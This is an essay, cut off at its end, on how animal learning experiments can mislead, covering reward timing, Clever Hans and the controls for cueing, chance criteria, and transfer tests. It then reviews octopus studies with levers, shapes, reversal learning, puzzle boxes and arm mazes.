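Dog trainers now use clickers widely, but the evidence for them is mixed. Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Click?*, combined studies of clickers and similar signals and found a medium-sized benefit. *Function matters*, a review of the research up to May 2017, found only five studies that compared clicker training with a control group. Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, taught 90 dogs to sit and stay for longer and longer periods, using food alone, food plus a spoken word, or food plus a clicker. The dogs that got only food did better than those that also heard the word.

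This weakens the method less than it sounds. A trainer standing next to a dog can hand over food almost at once, so there may be little delay to fill. An octopus has to wait longer for a piece of prawn to come down a tube.

Signaling the wait for a reward also helps. In *Social Coordination Maintained by Progressive Delay of Coordination-Dependent Reinforcement*, pairs of subjects had to coordinate their responses to earn a reward that came later and later. Most pairs kept going longer when a signal marked the delay.

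Sickness is a major exception to the rule that delay weakens learning. Garcia found that rats learned to avoid a sweet taste almost as well when the sickness came 30 minutes later as when it came at once. Similarly, rats short of the vitamin thiamine drank more of a sweet drink if they got a thiamine injection afterwards, and a half-hour delay made little difference. When the cue was smell alone, the usual rule held, and a 30-minute delay eliminated the learning.

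Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, worked out how a mouse's brain can link a flavour to sickness that comes later. They gave mice grape Kool-Aid, a new flavour to them, and made them feel ill half an hour later. In the central amygdala, a region deep in the brain, 34% of the recorded neurons responded to the new flavour, compared with 11% for water. These neurons went quiet after the drink instead of staying active until the sickness arrived, and the sickness signal from the hindbrain then reactivated them. The neurons it reactivated most strongly also responded more to the flavour days later. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026), in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, found that the chemical messenger acetylcholine helps the brain make this link across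 the delay. Nobody has found learning over delays of several hours with ordinary signals and rewards, so an experimenter who isn't studying poisoning should keep the delay short.

An animal may not have learned an act from the reward that follows it, even when the reward is immediate. In a 1946 experiment, Edwin Guthrie and George Horton put cats one at a time into a transparent box with a pole that opened the door when touched. The cats repeatedly rubbed against the pole in much the same way, and for over 30 years textbooks treated this as a habit they had learned by escaping. In 1979, according to Garcia, Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard put cats in a similar box but gave them no escape or other reward for rubbing. The cats still rubbed the pole, as pet cats rub against their owners' legs. An easy check is to test some animals without the reward and see whether they still perform the act.

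### When punishment stops the answers

Punishing wrong answers as well as rewarding right ones gives the animal information that missing food may not, and punishment doesn't depend on appetite. Much of the older work on octopuses used shock alongside food for these reasons. However, an animal can avoid all punishment by refusing to answer.

Suppose a wrong choice brings a shock, and an animal has learned the problem perfectly but is now afraid of the apparatus. In a session of 20 trials, it answers 8, all correctly, and refuses the other 12. If the computer counts missing answers as errors, the animal scores 40%, which is worse than guessing. If the computer counts only answered trials, the animal scores 100%. Neither score is right on its own, so experimenters should record refusals separately from mistakes.

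Fear can stop an animal from responding even without a shock. Campbell and Lee describe a standard test in which experimenters put a hen in an unfamiliar arena and measure how much it moves. Hens often freeze for the whole test, which leaves no movement to compare. Letting the animal settle in first may help.

The timing of punishment also matters, and can reverse its effect. Male Siamese fighting fish will learn a response that makes a mirror appear, because they display aggressively at their reflection. In *Effects of shock on mirror reinforced behavior*, Grabowski and Thompson also shocked the fish. A shock straight after the response, as the mirror appeared, made the fish respond less. A shock 30 seconds later, as the mirror disappeared, made them respond more, as did shocks unrelated to their behavior. Grabowski and Thompson suggest that these shocks made the chance to display more attractive.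 Someone who saw only the response rates might have mistaken the late shock for a reward.

### What an animal will pay

An animal that picks food over a brush might want the brush almost as much, or hardly at all. An experimenter can find out by increasing the effort needed to reach each one. Animal welfare researchers have made animals squeeze through narrow gaps or push weighted doors to reach things, and Campbell and Lee report that, by this sort of measure, dairy cows value access to a brush as much as food. An economist would plot the result as a *demand curve*, which shows how much of something the animal gets at each level of effort.

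In an invented example, a rat lives in a cage with two levers. Pressing one earns food pellets, and pressing the other earns short turns on a running wheel. Each day the experimenter changes how many presses the rat must make for one pellet or one turn.

| Presses per item (invented) | Pellets earned | Total presses for food | Wheel turns earned | Total presses for wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
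| 5 | 96 | 480 | 60 | 300 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 30 | 300 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 10 | 200 |
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 2 | 80 |

If each takes one press, the rat seems to want food pellets and wheel turns equally. When the number of presses required for each reward doubles from 10 to 20, it earns only 11% fewer pellets but 67% fewer wheel turns. The usual measure of this is *elasticity*, the change in the logarithm of the amount earned divided by the change in the logarithm of the presses required. For food it is ln(80/90) ÷ ln(20/10), or about −0.17, and for the wheel it is about −1.58. As the requirement rises, an animal works more in total if its elasticity is between 0 and −1, and less if it is below −1.

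The slope is more useful than the height of the curve, because the height depends on how big a pellet is or how long a turn on the wheel lasts. A quicker version, the *progressive-ratio schedule*, increases the work required after every reward until the animal stops. The last requirement the animal meets is its *breaking point*. *I'm Not Like the Others* (Fernandez and Lattal, 2025) lists both progressive-ratio schedules and preference tests among the methods for judging an animal's quality of life. Whether working for a reward shows that the animal feels anything is a separate question.

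Demand curves can misrepresent how much an animal values a reward. An animal that expects a free meal after the session has less reason to work during it, and a lever that is easy for a rat may be hard for a hen to use. In the worst case, the Brelands' pigs delivered fewer and fewer coins while going hungry, so a demand curve based on those coins would have wrongly suggested that they hardly cared about food. The task has to be one that the reward doesn't disrupt. The method also needs a reward the subject will work for, which is a problem with subjects whose goals nobody knows, such as neurons grown in a dish.

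### Working for something other than food

The fighting fish earned no food from the mirror, but the event it produced was enough to keep them responding. Events can also be too attractive. The Brelands trained chickens to swing a small bat at a ball, rewarding good hits with food, and kept them in a cage beside the playing field. When the Brelands removed the cage to photograph the act, the chickens chased the ball all over the field and pecked at it, though this never earned them anything.

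It is harder to show that an animal likes being in control, and not just the thing it controls. Some evidence comes from *contrafreeloading*, in which an animal works for food even though the same food is freely available. Fernandez and Lattal cite studies that have used it with giraffes, maned wolves and grizzly bears, partly to find ways of making captivity more interesting. They also cite studies in which domestic cats and dogs preferred the free food, so a preference for working for food is probably not universal.

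Even a clear case of contrafreeloading, in which an animal works for food it could get for free, has several possible explanations. The animal may be checking whether the other source of food still works, or it may enjoy the work itself, as a pig presumably enjoys rooting. A cleaner test would use no food and offer the animal two places to sit, one with a lever that turns on a light and one where the same light comes on just as often by itself. If the animal kept choosing the place with the lever, the light alone would not explain its preference, but it might dislike surprises rather than like control.

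## How can one tell that the animal is solving the problem that was set?

An animal can give right answers without solving the problem. The best-known case is Hans, a horse who became famous in Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for years, and Hans seemed able to read, spell, add, tell the date and recognise musical notes. He gave most of his answers by tapping his right forefoot. Other people could also get correct answers from him, so a trick by von Osten seemed unlikely.

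### The horse who watched people

*Clever Hans* (1907) describes the experiments that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran on the horse in 1904. He mainly compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When the questioner had seen the number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials. When only Hans had seen the card, he was right in 8% of 49 trials. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men knew the total.

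Even in trials where the questioner didn't know the answer, a bystander could give it away. Hans named the right day of the week for 4 of 14 dates in such trials, and it turned out that his keeper was standing nearby and knew the days for those four.

Pfungst then tried to find out which sense Hans was using. With large blinders on, Hans was right in only 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, Pfungst couldn't tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peeked round the edge, and Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted such doubtful trials as ones in which the horse couldn't see. Counted that way, Hans was right about 53% of the time without seeing the questioner, which would have suggested that he didn't need his eyes.

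Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. People who asked Hans a question leaned forward a little to watch his foot, and he began to tap. When he reached the right number, their heads jerked up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst could then produce any answer he liked. He asked for 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, and Hans stopped at 20.

Pfungst also tested whether von Osten's movements were unusual. In the laboratory he took the horse's place, tapping with his hand while 25 people each thought of a number. All but two of them made the same kind of movement, usually by less than a millimetre, and none worked out what he was looking for. Even people who knew about the movements found them very hard to suppress. An experimenter's promise to keep still is therefore a weak safeguard, and it is better if the people the animal can see don't know the answer.

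Hans had learned to tell a still head from one that had just moved very slightly, a difficult discrimination but not the one his owner thought he was teaching.

### Other ways to be right

Experimenters have since built up a stock of controls for this and other shortcuts.

| Shortcut | How it earns the reward | Control |
|---|---|---|
| People's movements | Someone who knows the answer gives it away | Keep that person out of sight, or make sure that nobody the animal can see knows the answer |
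| Traces of food | The rewarded option smells of food, or of the last animal's success | Clean the apparatus, put food out of reach behind both options, and run some trials with no food |
| A favoured side | The reward happens to be on that side more often | Reward both sides equally often, in an irregular order |
| Memorised items | The animal learns the answer to each item separately | Test it with items it has never met |

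Psychologists in Leipzig guarded against cues from people when they tested Rico, a border collie whose owners said he knew the names of more than 200 objects. An experimenter laid out ten objects in one room, then joined the owner and the dog in another. The owner asked for an object by name and Rico went to fetch it alone, so nobody could reveal the right one by looking at it. He fetched the correct object 37 times out of 40, where guessing would have produced about four correct choices.

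People in the room can also affect an animal's score without hinting at the answer, even when a computer runs the trials. Lin, Muramatsu and Yamamoto (2024), in *Audience presence influences cognitive task performance in chimpanzees*, analyzed six years of records from six chimpanzees who touched numerals on a screen in ascending order. When more experimenters were present, the chimpanzees did slightly worse on the easiest version and slightly better on the hardest, in which the remaining numerals disappeared after the first touch. Because the study used old records rather than a planned experiment, something else about the days with more experimenters may have caused these differences.

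Varying the side of the reward to control for a favoured side can introduce other patterns that an animal can exploit. If the reward alternates between left and right, an animal that alternates will always be right. A random order avoids this but sometimes puts the reward on the same side six times in a row, which can teach an animal to stay there. Many experimenters therefore limit the runs, but this makes the next side partly predictable. If the reward never falls on the same side more than twice running, and the order is otherwise random, an animal that always goes to the side opposite the last reward will be right two times in three. With a limit of three, it will be right four times in seven. The experimenter therefore has to check whether the animal's choices follow such rules, as well as whether its score is above 50%.

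### Could it be luck?

An animal that guesses between two options has about a six in a thousand chance of scoring 16 or more out of 20. The 20 trials can produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely sequences of right and wrong choices. Of these, 4,845 have exactly 16 right, 1,140 have 17, 190 have 18, 20 have 19 and 1 has 20. They add up to 6,196, and 6,196 ÷ 1,048,576 is about 0.006.

That figure applies to a single session chosen in advance. Most experimenters train an animal until it reaches the criterion, which gives a guessing animal a new chance every session. Its probability of scoring 16 or more at least once in *m* sessions is 1 − (1 − 0.0059)^*m*.

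| Sessions of 20 trials | Guessing animal scores 16 or more at least once | Guessing animal does so twice in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | not possible |
| 10 | 6% | 0.03% |
| 40 | 21% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 45% | 0.34% |

The risk that some animal passes by chance grows with the number of animals tested. If eight animals guess for 40 sessions each, the chance that at least one reaches the criterion once is about 85%. The chance that at least one reaches it in two consecutive sessions is about 1%, so experimenters often require the score twice. If any two of the 40 sessions count, rather than two in a row, each guessing animal alone has a more than 2% chance of passing.

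The archerfish that learned human faces had to score 71% in two consecutive sessions of at least 21 trials. A fish that was guessing would do this in a given pair of sessions no more than about 0.15% of the time. Over the 14 sessions that the slowest fish took, the chance rises to at most about 2%. This is one reason to look at how an animal performs after it reaches the criterion, because one that was only lucky should drop straight back to 50%.

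None of this would have caught Hans, who was right far too often to be lucky.

### Bees with a new sense to work in

A transfer test, like the one that gave the archerfish new faces, guards against an animal that has simply memorised the answers.

Honeybees, whose brains have fewer than a million neurons, provide a striking example. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews the experiments that Giurfa and his colleagues published in 2001. They used a *matching-to-sample* task, in which the subject sees one stimulus, the sample, and then has to choose the option that is the same. Each bee flew past a sample at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and reached a fork where a stimulus marked each arm. The arm that matched the sample had sugar water at the end, and its side varied at random.

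One group of bees trained for 60 trials with blue and yellow discs. A bee in this group could have been right every time by forming two separate habits, "blue at the door, go to blue" and "yellow at the door, go to yellow", without treating the two cases as alike. Those habits would not help with black and white stripes, but when Giurfa and his colleagues tested the group with vertical and horizontal stripes, the bees chose the stripes that matched. Bees that had trained with stripes also matched colours. In another experiment the rule carried over between smells and colours, so it can't have depended on a visual resemblance between the old and new stimuli.

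Sceptics have suggested that the bees were only following a foraging habit. A bee tends to stick to one kind of flower while it provides food, and this might look like a rule to choose the same thing again. Giurfa replies that a bee sticks to a flower because it has found food there, and the bees found none at the sample. Other bees also learned the opposite rule, to choose whichever option differed from the sample, which a habit of staying with the same thing would have prevented. The second reply seems to me stronger evidence, because training one group on each rule guards against any built-in preference, including ones nobody has thought of.

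The bees were experienced foragers, and nobody knows what they had already learned outdoors, though their first choices in training were random. Testing them one at a time was also important. Giurfa criticises a later experiment on bumblebees in which a whole colony could enter the arena at once. The experimenters counted choices but couldn't tell how many bees had made them, so a few good learners, or a single very active bee, could have produced the result.

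A computer model based on the mushroom bodies, the part of the bee's brain that stores memories, can reproduce the bees' scores on both rules. Giurfa takes this as a sign that the ability needs little machinery. It could equally suggest that matching is less impressive than it sounds.

### Pigeons, monkeys and a thousand pictures

B. F. Skinner thought that pigeons matched by rote, learning a separate chain of sample, choice and food for each stimulus. Zentall (2023), in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, describes a test of this that used very few stimuli. He and a colleague trained some pigeons to choose the shape that matched a sample, either a circle or a plus sign, and others to choose the shape that didn't match. Then all the birds switched to red and green. Half kept their old rule and half had to learn the opposite one. The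 birds that kept their rule learned faster, whereas the two halves should have found the colours equally hard if they had learned only about circles and pluses.

The result can also depend on which new stimuli the experimenter picks. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* reports that pigeons and monkeys both transferred what they had learned to a new colour and a new form, but not to two new forms.

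An animal can solve a matching task by going to whichever option looks more like the sample, a weakness that the psychologist David Premack raised and Blaisdell and Cook (2005) repeat. Premack preferred a *same/different* task, in which the animal has to give one answer when the stimuli are identical and another when they aren't. In a version by Jeffrey Katz and Anthony Wright, a pigeon pecked at a photograph and then saw a second one. It had to peck the second photograph if the two were the same, or a white square beside them if they differed.

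Katz, Wright and their colleagues trained animals on 8 pictures and tested them on new ones, then repeatedly doubled the training set and tested again, up to 1,024 pictures. Eight pictures make only 64 ordered pairs, and an animal could learn them all, but 1,024 make more than a million. After training on the first 8, pigeons, rhesus monkeys and capuchin monkeys showed no sign of having learned the general same/different rule. They did better on new pictures as the set grew, and Wright Lab's *Monkey & Pigeon Same/Different Abstract-Concept Learning* reports that they eventually did as well on new pictures as on familiar ones.

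Clark's nutcrackers, birds of the crow family, did somewhat better at the start. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) reports that they had partly learned the rule after 8 pictures, and that their scores on new pictures then rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the set size.

The number of pictures a pigeon starts with seems to matter less than the total it is trained on. *Training with Different Initial Set Sizes and Same/Different Concept Learning in Pigeons* describes four groups that began with 8, 32, 64 or 1,024 pictures. All four eventually got about 80% correct on new pictures. But when the groups that had started with fewer pictures reached a given set size, they did worse on new pictures than a group that had started at that size. Pigeons probably rely on memory for as long as it works, and with a small set it works for a long time.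 Six pigeons that had mastered 1,024 pictures got worse at new ones after they went back to training on 8, although they stayed well above chance.

Even good transfer leaves doubt about which rule the animal learned. Maes, De Filippo and colleagues (2015), in *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans*, point out that Katz and Wright's pigeons might have been responding to whether they had seen a given picture a moment ago. In other experiments, animals judged whole arrays of small icons and could have responded to variety without comparing one icon with another, since sixteen identical icons have no variety and sixteen different ones have a lot. Zentall reports that pigeons gave in-between responses to arrays in which only some icons matched, as an animal judging variety would.

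Maes and colleagues used a test in which following a rule and going by resemblance lead to opposite choices. Rats learned that pressing a lever would bring water when either of two signals, such as a buzzer or a flashing light, came alone, but not when they came together. With another two signals, only the pair meant water. The rule in both cases was that a pair means the opposite of its parts. The rats then learned about two more signals separately before meeting them as a pair. A rat that had grasped the rule should expect the pair to mean the opposite of its parts, while one that went by resemblance should expect it to mean the same. Rats and pigeons went by resemblance, while adult humans in similar experiments applied the rule. Without such a test, an animal that had learned every training problem perfectly might have seemed to know the rule.

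### Lloyd Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out the principle behind all these controls, that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn and knew that he had first lifted it by accident while looking out through the railings, but a visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought Tony understood latches.

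People use the canon because they are quick to see minds like their own in animals. Hans fooled intelligent, honest observers who could examine him closely. The canon also leads to better experiments, since anyone who wants to claim that an animal is using a rule has to think of simpler explanations and test them.

One objection to always choosing the simplest explanation is that this is a bias too. Experimenters who do so will rarely credit an animal with abilities it lacks, as people did with Clever Hans, but they will often miss abilities it has, especially if its brain is small. Menzel and Giurfa (2006), in *Dimensions of Cognition in an Insect, the Honeybee*, make this complaint about research on how bees find their way home. Some biologists hold that a bee has only a set of simple routines, such as following a learned direction and turning at a landmark, and nothing like a map. Menzel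 and Giurfa answer that most of the evidence came from insects trained to follow one route, and such experiments can only reveal route-following. When experimenters released bees without route training several hundred metres from the hive, the bees got home from all directions.

They accept the preference for simple explanations as a warning but not as a ban, and they question whether the supposedly simple account is simpler. One map might be simpler than many separate routines. Memory is a "lower" process than judging sameness, but a pigeon relying on memory alone with 1,024 pictures would need to store the answers to more than a million pairs. At that size, the rule is the simpler explanation. The canon is useful for choosing the next experiment, but it is a poor way to decide the answer when nobody has run one.

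### When the test is also a lesson

An animal that passes every control may still not have had the ability when the experiment began. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warn that a tester who spends a long time looking for the interface that suits a subject best may train the subject without meaning to. The final score then mixes the ability it had at the start with the ability it could acquire. In theory the effect has no limit. For any universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, there is some sequence of inputs that would make it behave as intelligently as the tester likes.

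Training cannot teach an animal to solve every problem, but it can change the animal a great deal. In Harry Harlow's experiments, which Zentall describes, monkeys solved a long series of discrimination problems, each with new objects. They learned new problems faster as they went, until they could often choose correctly on the second trial. Someone who tested these monkeys only at the end would have found an ability that came at least partly from the earlier problems.

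The pigeons' scores with a thousand pictures likewise show that a pigeon can learn to judge whether two pictures are the same, but not that a pigeon in a park does so. The bees are better evidence of an ability that existed before training, since they needed only 60 trials, though it is hard to say how much training is too much.

The experimenter can record how quickly each animal learns as well as its final score, and can look at the first few trials with new items, before it has learned from rewards on those items. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that learning from earlier attempts is not a problem with some artificial subjects, because the tester can reset them before each attempt. An octopus can't be reset, so the nearest equivalent is to use a previously untested octopus for each new version of the apparatus, which requires many more octopuses.

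## What have octopuses done in tasks designed for them?

In the 1950s Peter Dews, a behavioural scientist at Harvard, tried to train three octopuses to pull a lever for food. He named them Albert, Bertram and Charles. Levers work well with rats because a rat presses, lets go and presses again, so the experimenter can count the presses. *Review Essay*, by the blogger kingcnut, quotes Dews's 1959 account at length.

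Albert and Bertram floated freely and worked the lever gently. Charles fixed several arms to the side of the tank, wrapped others round the lever and pulled hard. He bent it several times and broke it on the eleventh day, which ended the experiment early. He also kept grabbing the lamp above the tank with his arms and pulling it towards the water. He spent much of his time with his eyes above the surface, squirting water at anyone who came near.

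Dews called these habits incompatible with pulling a lever. kingcnut replies that an octopus could do both, and suspects that octopuses seem slow in laboratories because they don't care about the tasks. That may be true of Charles, but the lever was also a problem. Octopuses tend to hold on to what they seize, so Dews couldn't get separate pulls to count and reward. A later team tried horizontal and vertical levers with other octopuses and failed for the same reason. One of the team's three octopuses happened to put an arm out of the water about twice an hour, so the team decided to reward that instead.

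*Pull or Push?* (Richter, Hochner and Kuba, 2016) cites Dews's experiment as a task that octopuses failed to learn. That seems too harsh, since two of the octopuses, Albert and Bertram, did pull the lever. A safer conclusion is that the lever was a poor way to find out what an octopus can learn.

### Rods, shocks and a visible hand

Most later experimenters used a task closer to hunting. The octopus sat in a brick den at one end of its tank, and the experimenter lowered two shapes on clear plastic rods at the other end and moved them up and down. The octopus swam out and attacked one, and got either a piece of fish or an electric shock from a probe. Boal (1996), in *A Review of Simultaneous Visual Discrimination as a Method of Training Octopuses*, reviewed every published experiment in which octopuses chose between two objects shown together, and found that many proved less than they seemed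 to.

One reason is that octopuses have strong preferences before any training. In 1959 Stuart Sutherland and W. R. A. Muntz trained an octopus to choose an upright rectangle over a flat one, and it was right 92% of the time. They then tested six octopuses, rewarding them at random. When the rectangles moved up and down, the octopuses chose the upright one in 21 of 22 trials. When the rectangles moved from side to side, they chose the flat one in 18 of 21. Octopuses apparently prefer to attack a shape that moves along its own length, as a fish does, so the first octopus may not have learned anything from its training.

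Another reason is that the octopus could usually see the experimenter. Octopuses pay attention to particular people. Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment at the Seattle Aquarium in which one keeper regularly fed eight giant Pacific octopuses and another touched them with a bristly stick. After two weeks all eight behaved differently towards the two keepers, although both wore the same uniform. An animal this observant might well pick up hints from an experimenter, as Clever Hans did.

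Boal tried to avoid giving the octopuses hints by standing behind barriers, so that she and the octopus couldn't see each other until it had chosen. Her four octopuses had to learn which of two kinds of seashell brought food. None learned, and all kept preferring the same kind of shell. In a later experiment, two octopuses did significantly better on the two days when a guest presented the stimuli than on the days when Boal did, and she couldn't explain why.

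Neither result proves that people had been cueing the octopuses in the older experiments. Her tanks were only 30 centimetres wide, and an attacking octopus spreads its arms to both sides, so an arm may touch the wrong object first. The octopus sometimes then shifts its whole body to that object. Boal found no strong evidence of learning in any of the experiments that used tanks this narrow.

When Boal compared the procedures, octopuses had learned more often in experiments that used shock, and in those that attached the food to the correct object. In the latter, the food itself may have guided them, because octopuses can find food by taste. She trained one octopus to choose a white shell with fish fastened behind it over a black shell that gave a shock. It chose white in all of its last ten trials. When she put fish behind both shells, it chose white in only 7 of 11. With no fish behind either,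 it chose white all eight times it responded. So it had probably learned the colour, but the smell or taste of fish behind the black shell could draw it away.

Shock causes a problem in reversal learning. After the rewarded and punished shapes are swapped, the octopus attacks the shape that used to bring food, gets a shock, and often stops attacking anything. To prevent this, several experimenters showed the newly rewarded shape by itself for a while and gave food for attacking it. This *pre-training* kept the octopuses attacking, but it also taught them which shape now brought food, and a reversal is supposed to measure how quickly an animal learns that from its own mistakes.

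A 1964 experiment by Mackintosh and Mackintosh used neither shock nor pre-training. Ten octopuses completed between 7 and 14 reversals each and generally got faster as they went. One eventually made only one error in a reversal, the fewest possible. But the octopuses could see the experimenter, and the criterion was 8 correct out of 10 in one day, which an octopus choosing at random would meet about one day in 18. Chance is too unlikely to explain 14 reversals, but it could have made some of them look faster than they were.

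J. Z. Young got the opposite result in other experiments from the 1960s. He swapped the shapes every day, whether or not his octopuses had learned the last version, and they performed worse with each swap. They also attacked less and less, so he may mostly have been measuring their willingness to take part.

### Four octopuses and a screen

Bublitz and colleagues set out to check this record in Rostock in 2017, with the monitor, curtains and feeding tube described earlier. They used no shock or pre-training. They didn't have to fix food to the stimulus, because the moving rod signalled a correct choice.

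The experimenters also tested for preferences first. They showed each octopus its two shapes in up to ten unrewarded trials, then rewarded the shape it had chosen less often. Three octopuses had to tell an upright rectangle from a flat one. The fourth preferred the upright rectangle so strongly that the experimenters gave it two new pictures, which roughly resembled a bird and a house.

All four octopuses learned the original problem, but only two completed a reversal. The table lists the number of errors at each stage, including those in the two sessions in which the octopus met the criterion. "Stopped" means that training ended before the octopus met the criterion.

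| Octopus | Rewarded first | Original problem | Reversal 1 | Reversal 2 | Reversal 3 | Reversal 4 | Reversal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flat rectangle | 21 | 305 | 93 | 90 | 28 | 102, stopped |
| 2 | Flat rectangle | 242 | 79 | 388, stopped | | | |
| 3 | Upright rectangle | 82 | 221, stopped | | | | |
| 4 | House | 9 | 847, stopped | | | | |

Octopus 1 was the one that succeeded. It found the first reversal far harder than the original problem, as rats and chickens often do, but then improved from 305 errors to 28. If it had been learning each reversal from scratch, the fourth should not have gone so much better than the first.

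It's less clear what had improved. An octopus that had worked out the pattern would switch after one unrewarded choice, but this one made 28 errors over 120 trials. Bublitz and colleagues found that it started the first three reversals far below 50% correct because it kept attacking the previously correct shape. It started the fourth at about 50%, and they suggest that by then it might have lost track of which shape was correct.

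Forgetting of this kind would by itself reduce the number of errors. Suppose an octopus needs 40 trials to learn the new answer. If it sticks to the old answer throughout, it makes 40 errors, but if it has forgotten the old answer and guesses, it makes about 20. So some of the drop in errors could come from a muddled memory rather than any skill at switching.

In its fifth reversal (last column), octopus 1 made 102 errors in 259 trials without reaching the criterion, and then stopped cooperating. Bublitz and colleagues think it was dying of old age, which is plausible. Even so, the evidence for improvement is four completed reversals by one animal, and two of those had about the same number of errors (93 and 90).

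The failures were not all alike. In its second reversal, octopus 2 was right in only 29% of 544 trials, far below chance, so it could tell the shapes apart but was choosing the wrong one. It had chosen the upright rectangle in all ten preference trials. It then learned quickly when the upright rectangle was rewarded, but did poorly when the flat one was rewarded again.

Octopus 3's result is harder to explain. It had preferred the flat rectangle, which brought the food in the octopus's first reversal, so its preference should have helped, but it was right half the time over 440 trials. Octopus 4 learned to choose the house in three sessions but hadn't unlearned this after 77 more. Bublitz and colleagues suspect that it had preferred the house from the start, and that seven preference trials were too few to reveal this. If so, it may have learned nothing in the original problem either.

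They offer several other explanations for the mixed results. Food may not matter much to octopuses, which usually have plenty of prey and are more at risk of being eaten than of going hungry. In one older experiment, octopuses began learning abruptly once the experimenters introduced shock. Octopuses may also be better suited to learning about places than shapes, since they leave their dens to hunt, find their way back, and sometimes change dens. The group's 2021 experiments used a left-or-right version of the same task.

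### A box that won't come out by pulling

Octopuses grab a new object and pull, a habit that ruined Dews's lever. Richter and colleagues used this habit to design a problem that an octopus would take up without much training but wouldn't solve by following its first impulse. They made a box that an octopus could get only if it stopped pulling.

Seven octopuses first learned to open an L-shaped box made of two halves, with legs 6 centimetres long and a piece of shrimp inside (level 0). Each octopus then stayed in a small compartment behind a plastic partition with a tight hole in it. The experimenters pushed one leg of the box into the hole from the other side, leaving the other leg sticking up outside. Pulling jammed the corner against the partition, so the octopus had to ease off, tip the box and lever the bend through the hole.

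Once the octopuses could do this through a clear partition (level 1), the experimenters changed one thing at a time. They made the partition opaque (level 2), turned the outer leg to point down (level 3), and then pointed it up, down, left or right in a random order (level 4). An octopus had five minutes for each trial. It had to succeed in at least 80% of trials on three days in a row at each of the first three levels, and on one day at each of the last two.

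All seven octopuses passed every level. At level 3, when a movement they had practised for at least six days no longer worked, five of the seven passed on the first day, though they took longer. At level 4, six of the seven passed on the first day, and they did about equally well whichever way the box pointed.

That last result has two possible explanations. The octopuses may have learned something general about the problem, for example that a stuck box will come through if they let go and tilt it. Or they may have tried one direction after another until the box moved, which would also work about equally well for all four. Richter and colleagues think it very likely that the octopuses used trial and error at level 4, but argue that they used other strategies earlier.

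There is no chance level to compare the scores with, because nobody knows how often an octopus would free the box in five minutes by fiddling with it. We therefore can't tell whether 80% is a high score. Counting the movements in each trial would be more useful, because an octopus that could see or feel which way the leg pointed should make the right movement first instead of trying everything.

The experiment shows that octopuses can restrain an impulse when doing so gets them food, and that their performance doesn't collapse when a detail of the problem changes. The conditions also suited them. They worked in their home tanks, nobody handled them with a net between trials, and each trial began when a new object appeared in a hole, which an octopus will investigate anyway.

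### Testing one arm at a time

When an octopus frees a box with its arms, it isn't obvious how much the rest of the animal contributes. Most of its neurons are in its arms, and according to Godfrey-Smith, even a surgically removed arm can still reach and grasp. So a problem that an octopus solves by touch may test its brain, its arms or both.

For their first octopus task, in 2011, Tamar Gutnick and her colleagues put food in one compartment of a transparent maze. The octopus could send in a single arm. At one point the route left the water, where the arm's chemical sense couldn't guide it, so the octopus had to watch the food and steer its arm by eye. Godfrey-Smith reports that the octopuses took a long time to learn this, but nearly all of them succeeded. Even then, the octopus seemed to choose the general route by eye while the arm felt its own way along.

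In the next task, octopuses couldn't see the arm they were using. *Do octopuses’ arms have a mind of their own?*, an article from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), describes an opaque, Y-shaped maze just big enough for one arm. The octopus put an arm in at the bottom and had to send it left or right. Both sides held food, so smell and taste couldn't give the answer, but a net covered the food on the wrong side. Five of six octopuses learned which way to go. They pushed or unrolled the arm straight into the tube instead of feeling their way along.

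For six other octopuses, one side of the Y was rough and the other smooth, and the correct texture could be on either side. Again, five learned the task. This time the arm moved slowly, felt the surface and either carried on or switched to the other tube.

Once an octopus had learned either maze, it could also solve it with arms it had never used there. This is the most important result for working out which part of the animal learned, because if each arm had learned for itself, a new arm should have started from nothing. Gutnick concludes that the learning happens in the brain and is then available to every arm. She describes the octopus as having "one brain and eight very clever arms" rather than nine brains.

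The conclusion is probably right, but transfer to new arms doesn't quite prove it. A ring of nerve fibres joins the arms, so information might in principle pass between them without going through the central brain. Showing where the memory is stored would require recording from the brain or damaging part of it. Gutnick says she doesn't know where in the brain the octopus stores what it has learned.

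Many researchers have believed that an octopus's brain doesn't know where its arms are, and kingcnut states this as a fact. Gutnick takes the left-or-right maze as evidence that the brain gets some information about what the arm is doing. But an octopus could also solve that maze by remembering the command it had sent, such as "push left", without feeling where the arm went. The rough-and-smooth maze is better evidence that an arm's sensations affect a choice the whole animal has learned to make, because only the arm inside could feel which side was rough, so remembering a command wouldn't be enough.

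A task on a screen mainly tests what an octopus can learn through its eyes, while a task with a tube tests something its arm and brain do together. An octopus's result on one need not predict its result on the other.

### Finding a crab in a mirror

Kieseler, Maechler and colleagues (2026), in *Octopus bimaculoides can learn to utilize a mirror to localize a reward*, tested whether a California two-spot octopus could see a crab in a mirror and go to where the crab really was. Some mammals and birds can do this, but nobody had shown it in an invertebrate.

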